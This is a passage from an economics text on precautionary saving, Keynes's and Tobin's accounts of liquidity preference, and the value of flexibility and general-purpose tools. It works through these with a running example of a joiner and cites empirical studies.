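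As β approaches 1, the target grows without limit. When savings earn interest and income does not grow, the condition for a finite target is *R*β < 1, where *R* is the interest factor. If *R*β is 1 or more, the agent will keep accumulating however wealthy it becomes.

The target is best understood as a ratio of wealth to normal income. Carroll (2009) notes in *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume Out of Permanent Income* that a lasting pay rise leaves a person below her target ratio, so for a while she saves part of the increase. Duffy and Orland (2025) report in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* that Jappelli and Pistaferri (2025) found people adjust their target wealth about one-for-one with their permanent income. The joiner would therefore want about twice the reserve if her normal income doubled.

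Precautionary savings are most useful against temporary losses of income. According to the working-paper version of *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, when one bad year tends to follow another, assets protect spending less well and require people to give up more consumption. If every change in income is permanent, impatient people who cannot borrow may as well spend what they earn, because a reserve would only delay the adjustment.

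*Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) studies households that give extra weight to bad outcomes when they value an uncertain future. In a two-period economy, increasing this weight makes households save more, which lowers the interest rate. This result may not hold when income is persistent.

### When the agent's own attitude to risk may change

In the buffer-stock model, the need for precaution fades as a person gets richer, because losing a job matters less to someone with large assets. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (Ma, Song and Toda, 2026) describes a saving motive that doesn't fade as wealth grows. It arises when a person may become less risk averse in future.

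Suppose someone has relative risk aversion of 4 this year and knows that it will be 2 next year. She has wealth *w*, no other income, no interest and no impatience. Marginal utility is *c*⁻⁴ now and *c*⁻² later, so her best plan satisfies

*c*⁻⁴ = (*w* − *c*)⁻², or *c*² = *w* − *c*.

With wealth of 2 she spends 1, or half, with 110 she spends 10, and with 10,100 she spends 100, or less than 1%. As consumption rises, its marginal utility falls more slowly next year than now, so when she is rich, almost any extra unit is worth more to her next year.

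Ma and colleagues extend this to an infinite horizon with risky income, risky returns and changing impatience. Under mild conditions, if an agent has any chance of becoming less risk averse in the next period, the share of its wealth that it spends tends to zero as its wealth grows. This result does not require income risk or return risk. It does not apply in the least risk-averse state, where the agent cannot become less risk averse and may spend a substantial share. If the agent is certain to become more risk averse, the share it spends tends to one. Uncertainty about future preferences therefore does not always encourage accumulation, because the effect depends on the direction of the expected change.

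The result also depends on how the model represents a change in risk aversion. In Ma and colleagues' formula, an agent that becomes less risk averse also comes to value high consumption much more than it did before. A person could surely become readier to gamble without valuing high consumption more. The same conclusion need not follow in a model that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, as Kimball and Weil's does.

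Ma and colleagues offer their theory to explain why the rich save so much. They cite an estimate that the richest 1% of American households have raised their saving rate from about 43% of disposable income to over 54% since the 1980s. The theory could explain this pattern, but so could a wish to leave money to children or to control a company.

### Working more as well as spending less

A person can also build precautionary savings by working more, which economists call precautionary labour supply. Carroll and Kimball mention this possibility in their survey but, like most of the literature, set it aside. It matters for the claim about general-purpose resources because a person who works more acquires new resources instead of only keeping more of what she has.

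With logarithmic utility and fixed hours, the joiner who earned 100 now and expected 50 or 150 later cut her spending to 88.8 and saved 11.2. Suppose she can now choose how much to work this year. Let *e* be her earnings, and suppose that the burden of earning one more unit is *e*/10,000, so it rises the more she already works. If her later income were safe, she would earn 100 and spend 100, since the burden of the last unit (0.01) would equal the marginal utility of spending it. When later income is risky, her best plan satisfies

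1/*c* = *e*/10,000 = ½ × 1/(50 + *e* − *c*) + ½ × 1/(150 + *e* − *c*).

She earns about 107.6, spends about 92.9 and saves about 14.7. She saves more than she did with fixed hours, although she cuts her spending by less. About half of the saving comes from extra work, which would not show up in data on spending alone.

Being able to work more later has the opposite effect. If the joiner could also choose her hours next year, after learning whether she has gained or lost 50, she would save only about 3.1 this year, because she could make up part of a loss by working longer. But if the loss comes from an injury or a collapse in orders, she cannot rely on longer hours and needs the savings.

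### How much household wealth is precautionary

Economists have tried to measure precautionary wealth by estimating how households' wealth varies with their income risk, after allowing for age, education and similar characteristics. They then calculate how much less wealth households would hold if they all faced the lowest risk in the sample.

*How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (Carroll and Samwick, 1998) uses data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. Ventura and Horioka report that it attributes between 32% and 50% of wealth in the sample to the extra uncertainty that some households faced compared with the safest group. They also cite two estimates for household saving rather than accumulated wealth. Skinner (1988) estimated that 56% of this saving was precautionary in the United States, and Dardanoni (1991) estimated more than 60%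 in the United Kingdom.

Other studies have found much less. Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese (1992) used a survey that asked Italian households how uncertain they were about their own earnings. They estimated that precaution accounted for only a few per cent of wealth, according to Carroll and Kimball's review. Fulford, in *The surprisingly low importance of income uncertainty for precaution* (2015), found that income uncertainty did not affect how much households held in liquid savings. Duffy and Orland report that he concluded households save more for unexpected expenses than for unexpected changes in income. Saving for unexpected expenses is also precautionary, but a study of income risk would not detect it.

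Business owners account for some of the difference. Their incomes are unusually variable, and they tend to be wealthy, partly because a business needs capital. A sample that mixes them with employees will therefore show a link between risk and wealth even if nobody in either group saves as a precaution. In *The Importance of Business Owners in Assessing the Size of Precautionary Savings* (2010), Hurst, Lusardi, Kennickell and Torralba argued that the large American estimates are very sensitive to this mixing. When they analyzed owners and other households separately, they estimated that precautionary savings made up less than a tenth of total wealth.

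Researchers also disagree because households have other ways to protect themselves. In an example from Ventura and Horioka, a prudent person has 10 now, expects 4 later, and saves 3 if nothing is risky. If her later income is instead equally likely to be 2 or 6, and she can only save, she saves about 3.3. If she can also buy, at a fair price, an asset that pays out in the bad case, she spends 2 on the asset and saves only 1, so she still sets aside 3 in total. A researcher who counted only her bank deposits would conclude that risk had made her save less.

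Economists have also estimated the strength of the motive indirectly, by modeling a household's whole life and finding the degree of risk aversion that best fits the data. According to Carroll and Kimball's survey, Gourinchas and Parker (2002) obtained a relative risk aversion of about 1.4 this way. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2005) estimated a median of 6.3 from older Americans' answers to questions about hypothetical gambles with their lifetime income. The joiner would save about 12.8 with the first figure and 20.9 with the second. Carroll and Kimball call the discrepancy unresolved.

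Such models depend on assumptions about the risks households face. Carroll and Kimball cite evidence that the figures Gourinchas and Parker used may overstate permanent income shocks by as much as 50%. *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026) shows that even a good statistical match may leave the amount of precautionary wealth uncertain. It compares several descriptions of how earnings change over time, all with the same average and the same covariances between earnings at different dates. They imply different amounts of precautionary wealth because they differ in how likely a severe fall is and how quickly earnings recover. The process most like a steady drift back towards the average implies the most wealth.

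An older way to estimate prudence is to infer it from how fast people's spending grows. *Prudential Saving* (Bostian and Heinzel, 2011) reports that Dynan (1993) used this method on American data and found relative prudence between 0.14 and 0.16. These estimates are hard to believe because, in the standard model, anyone with constant relative risk aversion should have relative prudence above 1.

The buffer-stock model suggests the problem was that spending growth reveals little about how strong the precautionary motive is. According to *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis*, the spending of people who hold a buffer stock grows on average as fast as their income, whatever their tastes. A more impatient person holds less wealth, which leaves her more exposed to risk. That exposure restrains her present spending until its growth again matches that of her income.

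### Cautious people in safe jobs

People choose their jobs, which further complicates all comparisons between occupations. Someone who dislikes risk may become a civil servant and save a lot, while someone comfortable with risk may start a business and save little. If so, the difference in saving between safe and risky jobs will understate how much risk would affect any one person's saving.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) used German reunification to avoid this problem. Before the Berlin Wall fell, East German civil servants and other East German workers faced similar income risk, so caution gave people little reason to prefer the civil service. Afterwards, income became much less certain for most East Germans, while civil servants received essentially the same secure jobs under the new government. Carroll and Kimball report in their survey that saving rates rose sharply among most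 East Germans but not among civil servants. In West Germany, where people had long been able to choose jobs to suit their attitude to risk, saving rates differed little between civil servants and others.

This is good evidence that income risk raises saving and that self-selection can hide the effect. But reunification changed much else. For example, most East Germans may also have expected lower average incomes, which would have raised their saving too.

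Self-selection also appears in a study done after the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Quiroga and Tanner (2024), in *Revealing risk preferences*, ran experiments and surveys with about 600 people six to eight weeks after the earthquakes. They tested for prudence among those badly affected, using a simplified version of Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's lottery choice. At first they found no link between prudence and saving. When they allowed for the possibility that prudent people choose steadier work, they found that people who had stable incomes and also saved were more prudent.

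The second result agrees with the German evidence but is weaker, because it is a correlation that appeared only after an adjustment, and many of the people studied had lost their homes and may have had little chance to save. Prudence was more directly linked to moving away from the affected area, which Quiroga and Tanner interpret as a way to reduce the chance of a future loss.

### Experiments on spending and saving

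Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly varying how uncertain people are. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending* (2024), Coibion, Georgarakos, Gorodnichenko and colleagues told randomly chosen European households economic forecasters' average prediction of growth, how far the forecasters disagreed, or both. They then used follow-up surveys to compare these households' spending with that of a control group. Households that had become more uncertain spent less over the following months, after allowing for changes in expected growth.

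Because the experiment assigned information at random, the difference in spending is unlikely to reflect differences in character. It shows that uncertainty can reduce spending separately from bad news about the average. But it covers only months of spending and doesn't show how much wealth such households would accumulate if the uncertainty lasted.

In a laboratory, experimenters can control both the risk and the ability to borrow. Duffy and Orland paid students to play short "lives" of three periods each. Income averaged 70 and ranged from 35 to 105 for some students and from 60 to 80 for others. Every student played 15 lives in which they could borrow in the second period and 15 in which they could not. Each period, students earned an amount proportional to the logarithm of what they chose to consume.

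The students' choices mostly changed with income risk as the theory predicts. But contrary to the study's main prediction, they did not save more in the first period when they knew they would be unable to borrow in the second. Duffy and Orland think the most important reason is that many people dislike debt. Someone who would avoid borrowing anyway loses little when it becomes impossible. Outside the laboratory too, a person's own rule against debt may have much the same effect as a lender's refusal.

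The experiment tests whether people can work out and follow a good plan, and the results were moderately encouraging, since the students' errors shrank by 13% to 25% as they gained experience. It does not show whether the students were prudent by nature, because the logarithmic payment rule makes prudent choices profitable for anyone who wants to earn more on average.

Bostian and Heinzel tried to measure people's prudence. They asked undergraduates to divide sums as large as hundreds of dollars between an immediate payment and a later one, with a real delay of at least a few days. Either the later income or the interest rate was risky. Excluding outliers, they estimated average relative prudence at 3.90, average relative risk aversion at 2.06 and the average elasticity of intertemporal substitution at 0.75. Kimball and Weil's formula, applied to the last two values, gives a relative prudence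 of 3.6, which is reasonably close to the estimate.

Subjects differed widely around the average, and Bostian and Heinzel describe the study as a pilot. They also assumed that their subjects were prudent, so the result is not evidence that people in general are prudent. They cite an earlier lottery experiment in which Deck and Schlesinger (2010) found that some subjects were imprudent.

The evidence that income risk raises saving is much stronger than the evidence on the size of the effect. Ventura and Horioka report that a survey by Lugilde and colleagues (2019) reached the same view. Estimates of precautionary wealth range from a few per cent of household wealth to about half. The highest are doubtful because they may count wealth that business owners hold for other reasons. The lowest are probably too low, because cautious people choose safe jobs and households protect themselves in ways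 that the studies don't measure. For ordinary employees, a share somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent seems most plausible, but no single study establishes that range. The range covers only income risk, so saving for illness or other large expenses would add to it.

### Cash in firms

Firms hold reserves too. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, found that the average ratio of cash to total assets at American industrial firms more than doubled between 1980 and 2006, from 10.5% to 23.2%. They attribute much of the rise to riskier cash flows. Firms also reduced their inventories and spent more on research and development over this period.

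A firm's motive for holding precautionary cash is similar to that of the joiner who cannot borrow. When a firm runs short, outside money may be expensive or unavailable, and it may have to give up profitable projects. A dollar of shortfall therefore hurts the firm more than a dollar of surplus helps it, even though a firm has no consumption to smooth and would have no prudence if it cared only about expected profit. The problem is worse for firms that do research, because lenders can seize and resell a building more easily than unfinished research.

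The figures measure cash as a share of assets, so part of the rise may come from firms holding less inventory and more cash.

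## Liquidity preference and the value of flexibility

A person who has decided how much to save must also decide what form to keep it in. Cash earns nothing, while lending it earns interest and buying a machine with it can bring in income. If the joiner has £30,000 and needs £3,000 for this month's bills, it is not obvious why she should keep the other £27,000 in cash.

### Three motives for holding cash

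Keynes named three motives for holding money. The transactions motive is the need for cash to bridge the gap between receiving money and spending it. The joiner may pay for timber in March and collect from her customer in June. How much cash she needs depends mostly on her turnover and the length of the wait, so this motive would exist even if she could foresee everything.

Keynes's precautionary motive for holding money covers sudden expenses, unexpected chances to buy something cheaply, and debts owed in money. If the joiner will owe £5,000 next year, £5,000 in cash will settle the debt whatever happens to other prices. Unlike precautionary saving, this motive concerns the form in which she holds her wealth, so she can act on it without saving more.

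The speculative motive is the hope of profit "from knowing better than the market what the future will bring forth". The profit depends on bond prices, which fall when interest rates rise. Suppose a bond pays £4 a year for ever and costs £100, so the interest rate is 4%. If the rate rises to 5%, a new buyer can get £4 a year for £80, so the old bond will sell for only £80. Someone who expects such a rise will hold cash and buy bonds after their price has fallen.

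Keynes pointed out that interest protects bondholders less against a fall in bond prices when rates are low. At 4%, the rate has to rise to about 4.17% within a year before the fall in price cancels the interest. At 2%, a rise to 2.04% is enough. Cash therefore becomes more attractive as interest rates fall, even if people are no more worried than before.

He also held that nobody would hold cash as a store of wealth unless future interest rates were uncertain. If everyone knew all future rates, the joiner could work out what any bond would sell for on the day she needed the money. As long as rates were positive, she would do better with a bond than with cash. Doubts about whether her customers will want staircases or kitchens do not by themselves give her a reason to prefer cash to bonds, but they matter if they might force her to sell a bond at a bad moment.

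### Yield, carrying cost and liquidity premium

In chapter 17 of his book, Keynes compared assets of every kind by what they offer their owners over a year. An asset may produce a yield, *q*. It may cost something to keep, through storage or decay, which he called its carrying cost, *c*. Its owner may also value being free to dispose of it, because this gives her convenience or security. The amount she would pay for that freedom is the liquidity premium, *l*, although at the end of the year she has no output to show for it. If *a* is the expected change in the asset's price, the total return in money is

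*a* + *q* − *c* + *l*.

In Keynes's example, houses mainly provide a yield, wheat mainly incurs a carrying cost, and money mainly provides a liquidity premium. The table uses invented figures for all three.

| Asset | Expected price change | Yield | Carrying cost | Liquidity premium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | −2% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Wheat | +7% | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3% |
| Money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% |

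The totals must be equal in equilibrium. If houses offered more than money, people would buy houses until rising prices eliminated the advantage.

This limits the demand for general-purpose resources. The joiner has a reason to hold money only while its liquidity premium is at least as large as the return she could get elsewhere. If a machine would earn her 12% a year after allowing for risk, and the liquidity premium on money is 3%, she would do better to buy the machine.

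For most goods, people quickly reach a limit on how much is worth holding. A small stock of timber is convenient, but a large one fills the workshop and warps. Money costs almost nothing to keep, so Keynes thought that people would add a great deal to their holdings for a small inducement. He had some sympathy for reformers who wanted to give money a carrying cost by requiring people to buy stamps at intervals to keep their banknotes valid.

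The premium also depends on institutions. Money is convenient partly because people owe their debts and receive their wages in it. It quickly loses its liquidity if people expect its supply to change sharply. Keynes suggested that land had carried a high liquidity premium in some agricultural societies, though he admitted the evidence was hard to measure.

### Money and distrust of forecasts

A year after the book appeared, Keynes (1937) restated its main ideas for his critics in *The General Theory of Employment* and gave uncertainty a larger role. By uncertainty he meant cases like the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, where he thought there was no basis for calculating any probability. He did not count the risk in roulette as uncertainty in this sense.

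People still have to act, so, according to Keynes, they assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, take current prices to reflect a sensible view of the future, and copy one another. These conventions can hold for years and then collapse suddenly. When they weaken, people turn to money. Keynes called their wish to hold it "a barometer of the degree of our distrust of our own calculations", and he took the interest they demand to part with it as a measure of how uneasy they are.

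This goes further than Keynes's earlier argument, which was about doubt over interest rates. It is also less clearly a claim about rational choice, since he said that people want money on partly reasonable and partly instinctive grounds. He wrote that possessing money calms people, which may well be true, but that gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that does not get anxious. The reasonable grounds must be that someone who distrusts her forecast has something to gain by keeping her wealth in a form she can redirect later.

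### Tobin's account

In *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, Tobin (1958) complained that economists had been drawing demand curves for cash for almost twenty years without properly explaining the behaviour behind them. He considered only savings the owner would not need to spend within the year. The owner could hold them as cash, which paid nothing, or as consols, government bonds that pay a fixed sum every year for ever.

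Tobin first reconstructed what he took to be Keynes's own theory, in which each investor has a definite view of next year's interest rate. If she expects 5%, she should put everything into consols when today's rate is above about 4.76%, since the interest will then outweigh any fall in price. Below that rate, she should hold only cash. The total demand for cash changes smoothly with the interest rate only because investors expect different future rates. On Tobin's reading, Keynes seems to have meant this disagreement when he wrote of uncertainty in the market, not doubt in any one investor's mind.

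The economist Wassily Leontief had objected that such a demand for cash could not last, because if the interest rate stays low for long enough, investors will come to think of it as normal and stop holding cash in expectation of a rise.

Tobin's alternative does not assume that investors are wrong. His investor does not know whether the price of consols will rise or fall, and she expects an average capital gain of zero. If she puts a share *x* of her savings into consols with interest rate *r* and keeps the rest in cash, her expected return is *xr*. Her risk, measured by the standard deviation of her return, is *x*σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the return on consols. Holding more cash therefore reduces her expected return and her risk in the same proportion.

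The simplest modern version assumes that she maximises

*xr* − ½γ*x*²σ²,

where γ measures her risk aversion. The gain from adding slightly more to her consols is *r* − γ*x*σ², which falls to zero when

*x* = *r*/(γσ²).

The risky share equals the expected return divided by the product of risk aversion and the variance. With an expected return of 4%, volatility of 20% and risk aversion of 2, the share is 0.04/(2 × 0.04), or 50%. If volatility rises to 28%, the variance almost doubles and the share falls to about 26%. With the same £30,000 in total savings, the joiner would keep £15,000 in consols in the first case and about £7,700 in the second.

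Tobin used quadratic utility, which makes the share proportional to *r*/(*r*² + σ²), and the share then falls in almost the same proportion. A person with quadratic utility has no prudence, but she would still move her savings into cash when bonds became riskier. Risk changes the form of saving through risk aversion and the amount through prudence.

An investor with no risk aversion would put everything into consols whenever their expected return was positive, however volatile they were. A risk-averse investor who maximises expected utility would still hold some consols in that case, because the first small purchase raises her expected return while adding almost nothing to the variance. Tobin's theory therefore does not explain why people would hold only cash when they still expect a positive return on bonds.

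The theory also depends on which asset is risky. Tobin left aside inflation, which affects cash and bonds alike. If the joiner mainly worries that money will lose its value, she has a reason to hold less money and more timber.

### Safe assets and money

One objection to Tobin is that his theory explains why people want safe assets but not why they want money. Cash is the safe asset in his model only because consols are the sole alternative. Suppose the joiner can also use a savings account that pays 2% and returns her deposit in full at a week's notice. She would then have no reason to keep long-term savings in cash. She could still use the formula to work out how much to hold safely, but she would hold that amount in the account.

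Safety and generality are different properties. A contract that guarantees the joiner timber at today's price protects her from one of her main risks, but she can't pay her rent with it. Shares in a large company are easy to sell on any working day, but at an unpredictable price.

Tobin took as given how much wealth people put into cash and bonds together, and asked only how they divide it between the two. He did not claim to explain the wider choice between money and a machine, which is the choice that matters for the claim about general-purpose resources.

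Post-Keynesian economists, who treat uncertainty without probabilities as central to Keynes's theory, criticize Tobin on different grounds. Hayes, in *The Liquidity of Money*, argues that Tobin reduced liquidity preference to a dislike of statistical risk. Tobin's formula requires a variance, and on Keynes's view nobody can supply one for the price of copper in twenty years. Hayes is concerned with the danger that people's long-term expectations will change, which nobody can foresee well enough to give it a probability.

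He therefore defines liquidity as the degree to which an asset's value, measured in consumer goods, is independent of such changes. A listed share is easy to sell but, by this definition, not very liquid. Farmland was slow to sell, but it may have been highly liquid in an agricultural society because its value was closely tied to that of the food people bought with their wages.

Post-Keynesians disagree among themselves about this. As Hayes recounts, Paul Davidson emphasised the costs of buying and selling, while Victoria Chick emphasised doubt about an asset's future selling price. Hyman Minsky thought money had a fixed value only in relation to debts and other payments set in money. Hayes calls his own interpretation novel. It depends on the contested view that Keynes assumed perfectly competitive markets for capital assets.

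The post-Keynesians are right that Tobin's formula doesn't help someone who has no idea what variance to use. But their reply only partly answers the objection about safe assets, since a government-insured deposit that pays interest is about as well protected as cash against a collapse in expectations. Their reply is also hard to test, because a premium for losses that are possible but have no probability could be almost any size. The difference between money and other safe assets is probably that everyone accepts money in payment, so its owner can put off deciding what to buy.

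### When a general tool beats a special one

Delaying a decision is worthwhile only under certain conditions, which an example with three tools illustrates. Suppose next year's customers will all want window frames or will all want kitchens, and the joiner can afford one new tool. A frame machine earns her 10 if they want frames and nothing if they want kitchens. A kitchen machine does the reverse. A general saw costs the same as either machine and earns 7 in whichever task she sets it up for. Let *p* be the probability that customers want frames.

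Suppose she has to buy the tool now but will see the orders before she sets it up. The saw then earns 7 for certain, while the frame machine earns 10*p* on average. The saw is better than the frame machine when *p* is below 0.7. By the same reasoning, it is better than the kitchen machine when *p* is above 0.3, so it is the best of the three when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Now suppose she must set up the saw and order materials before she knows what customers want. If she sets it up for frames, it earns 7 whenever the frame machine would have earned 10, and nothing otherwise. If she sets it up for kitchens, the kitchen machine beats it in the same way. The saw can never beat the better of the two machines, however uncertain she is and however much she dislikes risk.

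Uncertainty therefore favours the general tool only if she learns something, even if not everything, before she commits it to a use. Suppose that frames and kitchens are equally likely, and that she gets a hint about what customers will want after buying the tool but before setting it up. The machines still earn 5 on average, because each can do only one job.

| Chance that the hint is right | Average earnings from the saw | Average earnings from either machine |
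|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 3.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 100% | 7 | 5 |

The saw becomes the better purchase once the hint is right more than about 71% of the time. In every row of the table, the joiner is equally uncertain on the day she buys, but the rows differ in how much she will learn later. Someone who knows very little about the future and does not expect to learn more in time has no reason to pay for a general tool.

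These figures compare average earnings, so they do not depend on risk aversion. An agent with linear utility would do no precautionary saving and hold no cash in Tobin's model, but would still buy the saw if it expected to learn enough. Risk aversion strengthens the preference for the saw. If the joiner has other wealth of 10 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, and will see the orders first, she prefers the saw to the frame machine until *p* reaches about 0.77, because the saw's earnings are certain.

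### Kreps and the value of larger menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the wish to keep options open a general mathematical form. He studied how a person ranks menus, which are sets of options from which she will later choose one. If she knew exactly what she would want, a menu would be worth as much to her as its best option, and adding worse options would not change its value.

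In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of someone unsure whether she will want salad or steak for dinner. Suppose she is equally likely to be in a light mood, when salad is worth 6 to her and steak 2, or to be hungry, when salad is worth nothing and steak 8. A menu with only salad is worth 3 on average, and one with only steak is worth 5. A menu with both is worth 7, because she can have salad when in a light mood and steak when hungry.

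Kreps assumed that there are finitely many options, that the person can rank all menus, and that her rankings are transitive. He added two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding the options in *B* to menu *A* makes it no better, then adding them to a larger menu that contains *A* makes that menu no better either.

He proved that a person's rankings meet these conditions exactly when we can represent them by a formula of the form

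*V*(*A*) = Σₛ max *u*(*x*, *s*), with *x* chosen from *A*.

*s* stands for a possible state of her future tastes, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is the value of option *x* in that state, weighted by how likely the state is. In this representation, she behaves as if she will learn her tastes before choosing the best option available. If the diner had to order a week ahead, before she knew her mood, the menu with both dishes would be worth 5, the same as the menu with only steak.

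The theorem shows that a larger menu is at least as good when it costs nothing extra, not that people should pay a lot for flexibility. In the dinner example, adding salad to a steak menu raises its value by 2, so a restaurant that charged 3 more for offering both would be a bad choice.

An observer also cannot tell from these rankings how uncertain the person is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that the standard representations cannot separate tastes from beliefs. The diner would rank menus the same way if she had only one chance in five of being hungry but her choice when hungry mattered four times as much relative to her choice in a light mood. Sadowski solves this by letting her choice of menu depend on events that others can observe. Ahn and Sarver combine her choice of menu with what she later orders, which reveals the probabilities if she correctly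 foresees her own choices. They also describe people who overlook some of their possible future tastes. Such people tend to undervalue flexibility because they won't give anything up to keep an option they cannot imagine wanting.

A preference for larger menus doesn't show that someone has probabilities in mind. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that it is equally consistent with extreme pessimism about one's future tastes. This helps the post-Keynesian case because it means a person can value flexibility without being able to calculate odds.

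Some people prefer fewer options. Someone on a diet may choose a restaurant that serves no cake, which violates Kreps's first condition. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, obtained a similar additive representation without either of Kreps's conditions, so rankings of menus can have an additive form even when more options are not always better.

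### Flexible positions and expected learning

Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy's *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984) models a person who chooses an initial position, receives some news, and may then move to another position at a cost. Roughly, one position is more flexible than another if she can move from it to every position she could reach from the other, at no greater cost, and perhaps to more. Many pairs of positions cannot be ranked this way, because each allows some moves that the other rules out.

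They show that a person will choose a more flexible position when her beliefs are more variable, meaning that she expects news to move her probabilities further from where they are now, although she does not know in which direction. A person whose beliefs will stay at even odds whatever happens is just as uncertain today, but her beliefs are not variable.

The three tools show why learning has this effect. If the joiner's probability for frames is *p* when she sets up the saw, it will earn her, on average, the larger of 7*p* and 7(1 − *p*). The graph of this function is V-shaped, so by Jensen's inequality its average rises when *p* becomes more spread out. The frame machine earns 10*p*, whose graph is a straight line, so spreading *p* out does not change its average.

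The comparison is clearest when the less flexible position allows no later change, as with the frame machine. When both positions allow some change, more learning can reduce the value of extra flexibility. Suppose one workshop gives the joiner both special machines, and another gives her both machines and also lets her do repair work that earns 7 whatever customers order. If she will learn nothing about the orders, she can expect to earn 5 in the first and 7 in the second. If she will know the orders in advance, she can earn 10 in either, so the option of repair work is worth nothing. Jones and Ostroy's principle therefore needs some restriction on the positions it compares.

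Money is an especially flexible position because its owner can exchange it for almost any other. Suppose the joiner's £20,000 frame machine would be worth £35,000 to her if demand for frames holds up, including £4,000 earned in the first year. If demand fails, she can sell the machine for £6,000. The two outcomes are equally likely, so buying now gives her an average gain of £500. If she waits a year and learns whether demand has held up, she will buy only if it has. She then misses the first year's £4,000 but still gains £11,000 in the good case, which averages £5,500 across the two outcomes. Keeping her money for a year is therefore worth £5,000 more on average than buying now.

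If she would learn nothing about demand during the year, she should buy now. Buying a year later would mean an expected loss of £1,500, because she would have missed the first year's earnings and would still not know whether demand would last. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so whether she should hold the money or spend it depends on whether waiting would tell her more about demand.

### Insurance, credit and a mix of special tools

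A person can often prepare for an uncertain future without a general resource. Suppose there is a 75% chance that customers will want frames, and the joiner will see the orders before she sets up a tool. The frame machine earns 7.5 on average, and the saw always earns 7. If she has other wealth of 10 and logarithmic utility, she prefers the saw, because the frame machine is worth the same to her as a guaranteed 6.8 or so.

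Suppose an insurer offers to pay her 10 if customers want kitchens, for a fair premium of 2.5. If she buys the frame machine and the policy, she will earn 7.5 whatever happens, which is better than the saw. Insurance makes it safe for her to specialise, and she would still choose to do so up to a premium of 3.

Insurance removes the risk but does not let her respond to what she learns. If frames and kitchens are equally likely, the insured frame machine earns 5 for certain, which is still less than the saw's 7. With fair insurance, a risk-averse person therefore chooses tools as a risk-neutral person would, and she still values generality when she expects to learn enough.

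A mix of special tools can also replace a general one. If the joiner can buy a half-size frame machine and a half-size kitchen machine for the price of one full-size machine, she will earn 5 whichever order comes. If she has to set up before learning which order it will be, this mix is the best choice for a risk-averse person who thinks the two orders equally likely, since it earns as much on average as either full-size machine and carries no risk. If the saw earned only 4, the mix would earn more than the saw even when she could see the order before setting up.

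A mix becomes less effective as the number of possible tasks grows. With five equally likely tasks, she would have to divide her money among five small machines and earn only 2 from whichever one she needed. A general saw that she could set up after seeing the orders would still earn 7. General-purpose resources probably have the greatest advantage when there are many possible uses and time to choose between them.

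Credit is a substitute for cash. Keynes observed that people don't need to hold idle cash for ordinary business or emergencies if they can easily borrow when the need arises, for instance through an overdraft. Long contracts can also shift risk to someone else. In Keynes's example, the owners of buildings often use long leases to pass much of the risk to the occupiers, who accept it because they value being able to stay.

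All these substitutes have limits. An insurer must be able to describe the event, check that it happened and price it, which is much easier for a fire than for a change in customers' tastes. A bank may cancel overdrafts in a crisis, when many customers want to use them at once. Money is still useful in situations that no contract covers, which may be the most defensible part of Keynes's claim about distrust.

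### One holder and a whole community

Wealth that gives one person flexibility may not give it to everyone at once. In chapter 12 of *The General Theory*, Keynes pointed out that a single investor can get out of an investment by selling it, but investors as a whole cannot. He compared the stock exchange to letting a farmer check his barometer after breakfast, take his capital out of farming that morning, and consider later in the week whether to put it back. An individual shareholder can do something like this, but only if someone else buys the shares, and the capital itself stays in the business.

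Suppose a hundred people in a town own equal shares in a flour mill worth £1 million. Any one of them can probably sell her share for about £10,000, so she may regard it as almost as good as cash. If all of them want to sell on the same day and nobody outside the town wants to buy, the price will fall until some of them decide to keep their shares, and all the capital will still be in the mill.

Keynes thought that such markets depend on a shared assumption that things will go on much as they are. While it holds, an investor need not worry about what her shares will be worth in ten years, which she cannot know, because she expects to be able to sell them before much has changed. If the assumption fails, few of the many investors relying on it can sell at the old price.

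People are more willing to pay for new factories when they believe they can sell their investment later. If they had to keep it for life, many would hoard or lend their money instead. For this reason, he did not conclude that governments should simply make investments harder to sell. He called the problem a dilemma, since the markets that encourage people to invest also make it easier for them to panic at the same time.

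Cash has a similar limit. One person can add to her cash by selling something, but the buyer then has less. In his 1937 article, Keynes explained that when everyone wants more cash in a crisis, there is little more to hold. Interest rates rise and the prices of securities fall until enough people give up trying to sell. Hayes sees an important difference between money and shares, because everyone who already holds money can keep its value when expectations change. But they can't all increase their holdings unless banks or the government create more money, although each pound may buy more if prices fall.

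A community that wants to be more flexible has to change the goods and equipment it owns. Keynes considered what liquidity would mean in an economy without money. Some equipment can help make a wider variety of goods, some makes goods whose value is steadier, and some returns its cost sooner, so its owners can reinvest the proceeds elsewhere. If the town fears people will stop buying flour, it could fit the mill to grind animal feed as well, but its people would gain nothing as a group by selling one another their shares.

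## Asset specificity: general-purpose assets or control

If the joiner buys the window-frame machine and demand fails, she can sell it for only £6,000. The low resale price can hurt her even if demand holds up, because a customer who knows about it can bargain down the price of her frames. Williamson's theory is mostly about this danger. The joiner can avoid it by buying a more general machine, or by keeping the special machine and protecting its value through a contract or ownership.

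### From many bidders to one partner

An asset's quasi-rent is its value in its present use minus its value in its next-best use. The joiner's machine had a quasi-rent of £14,000.

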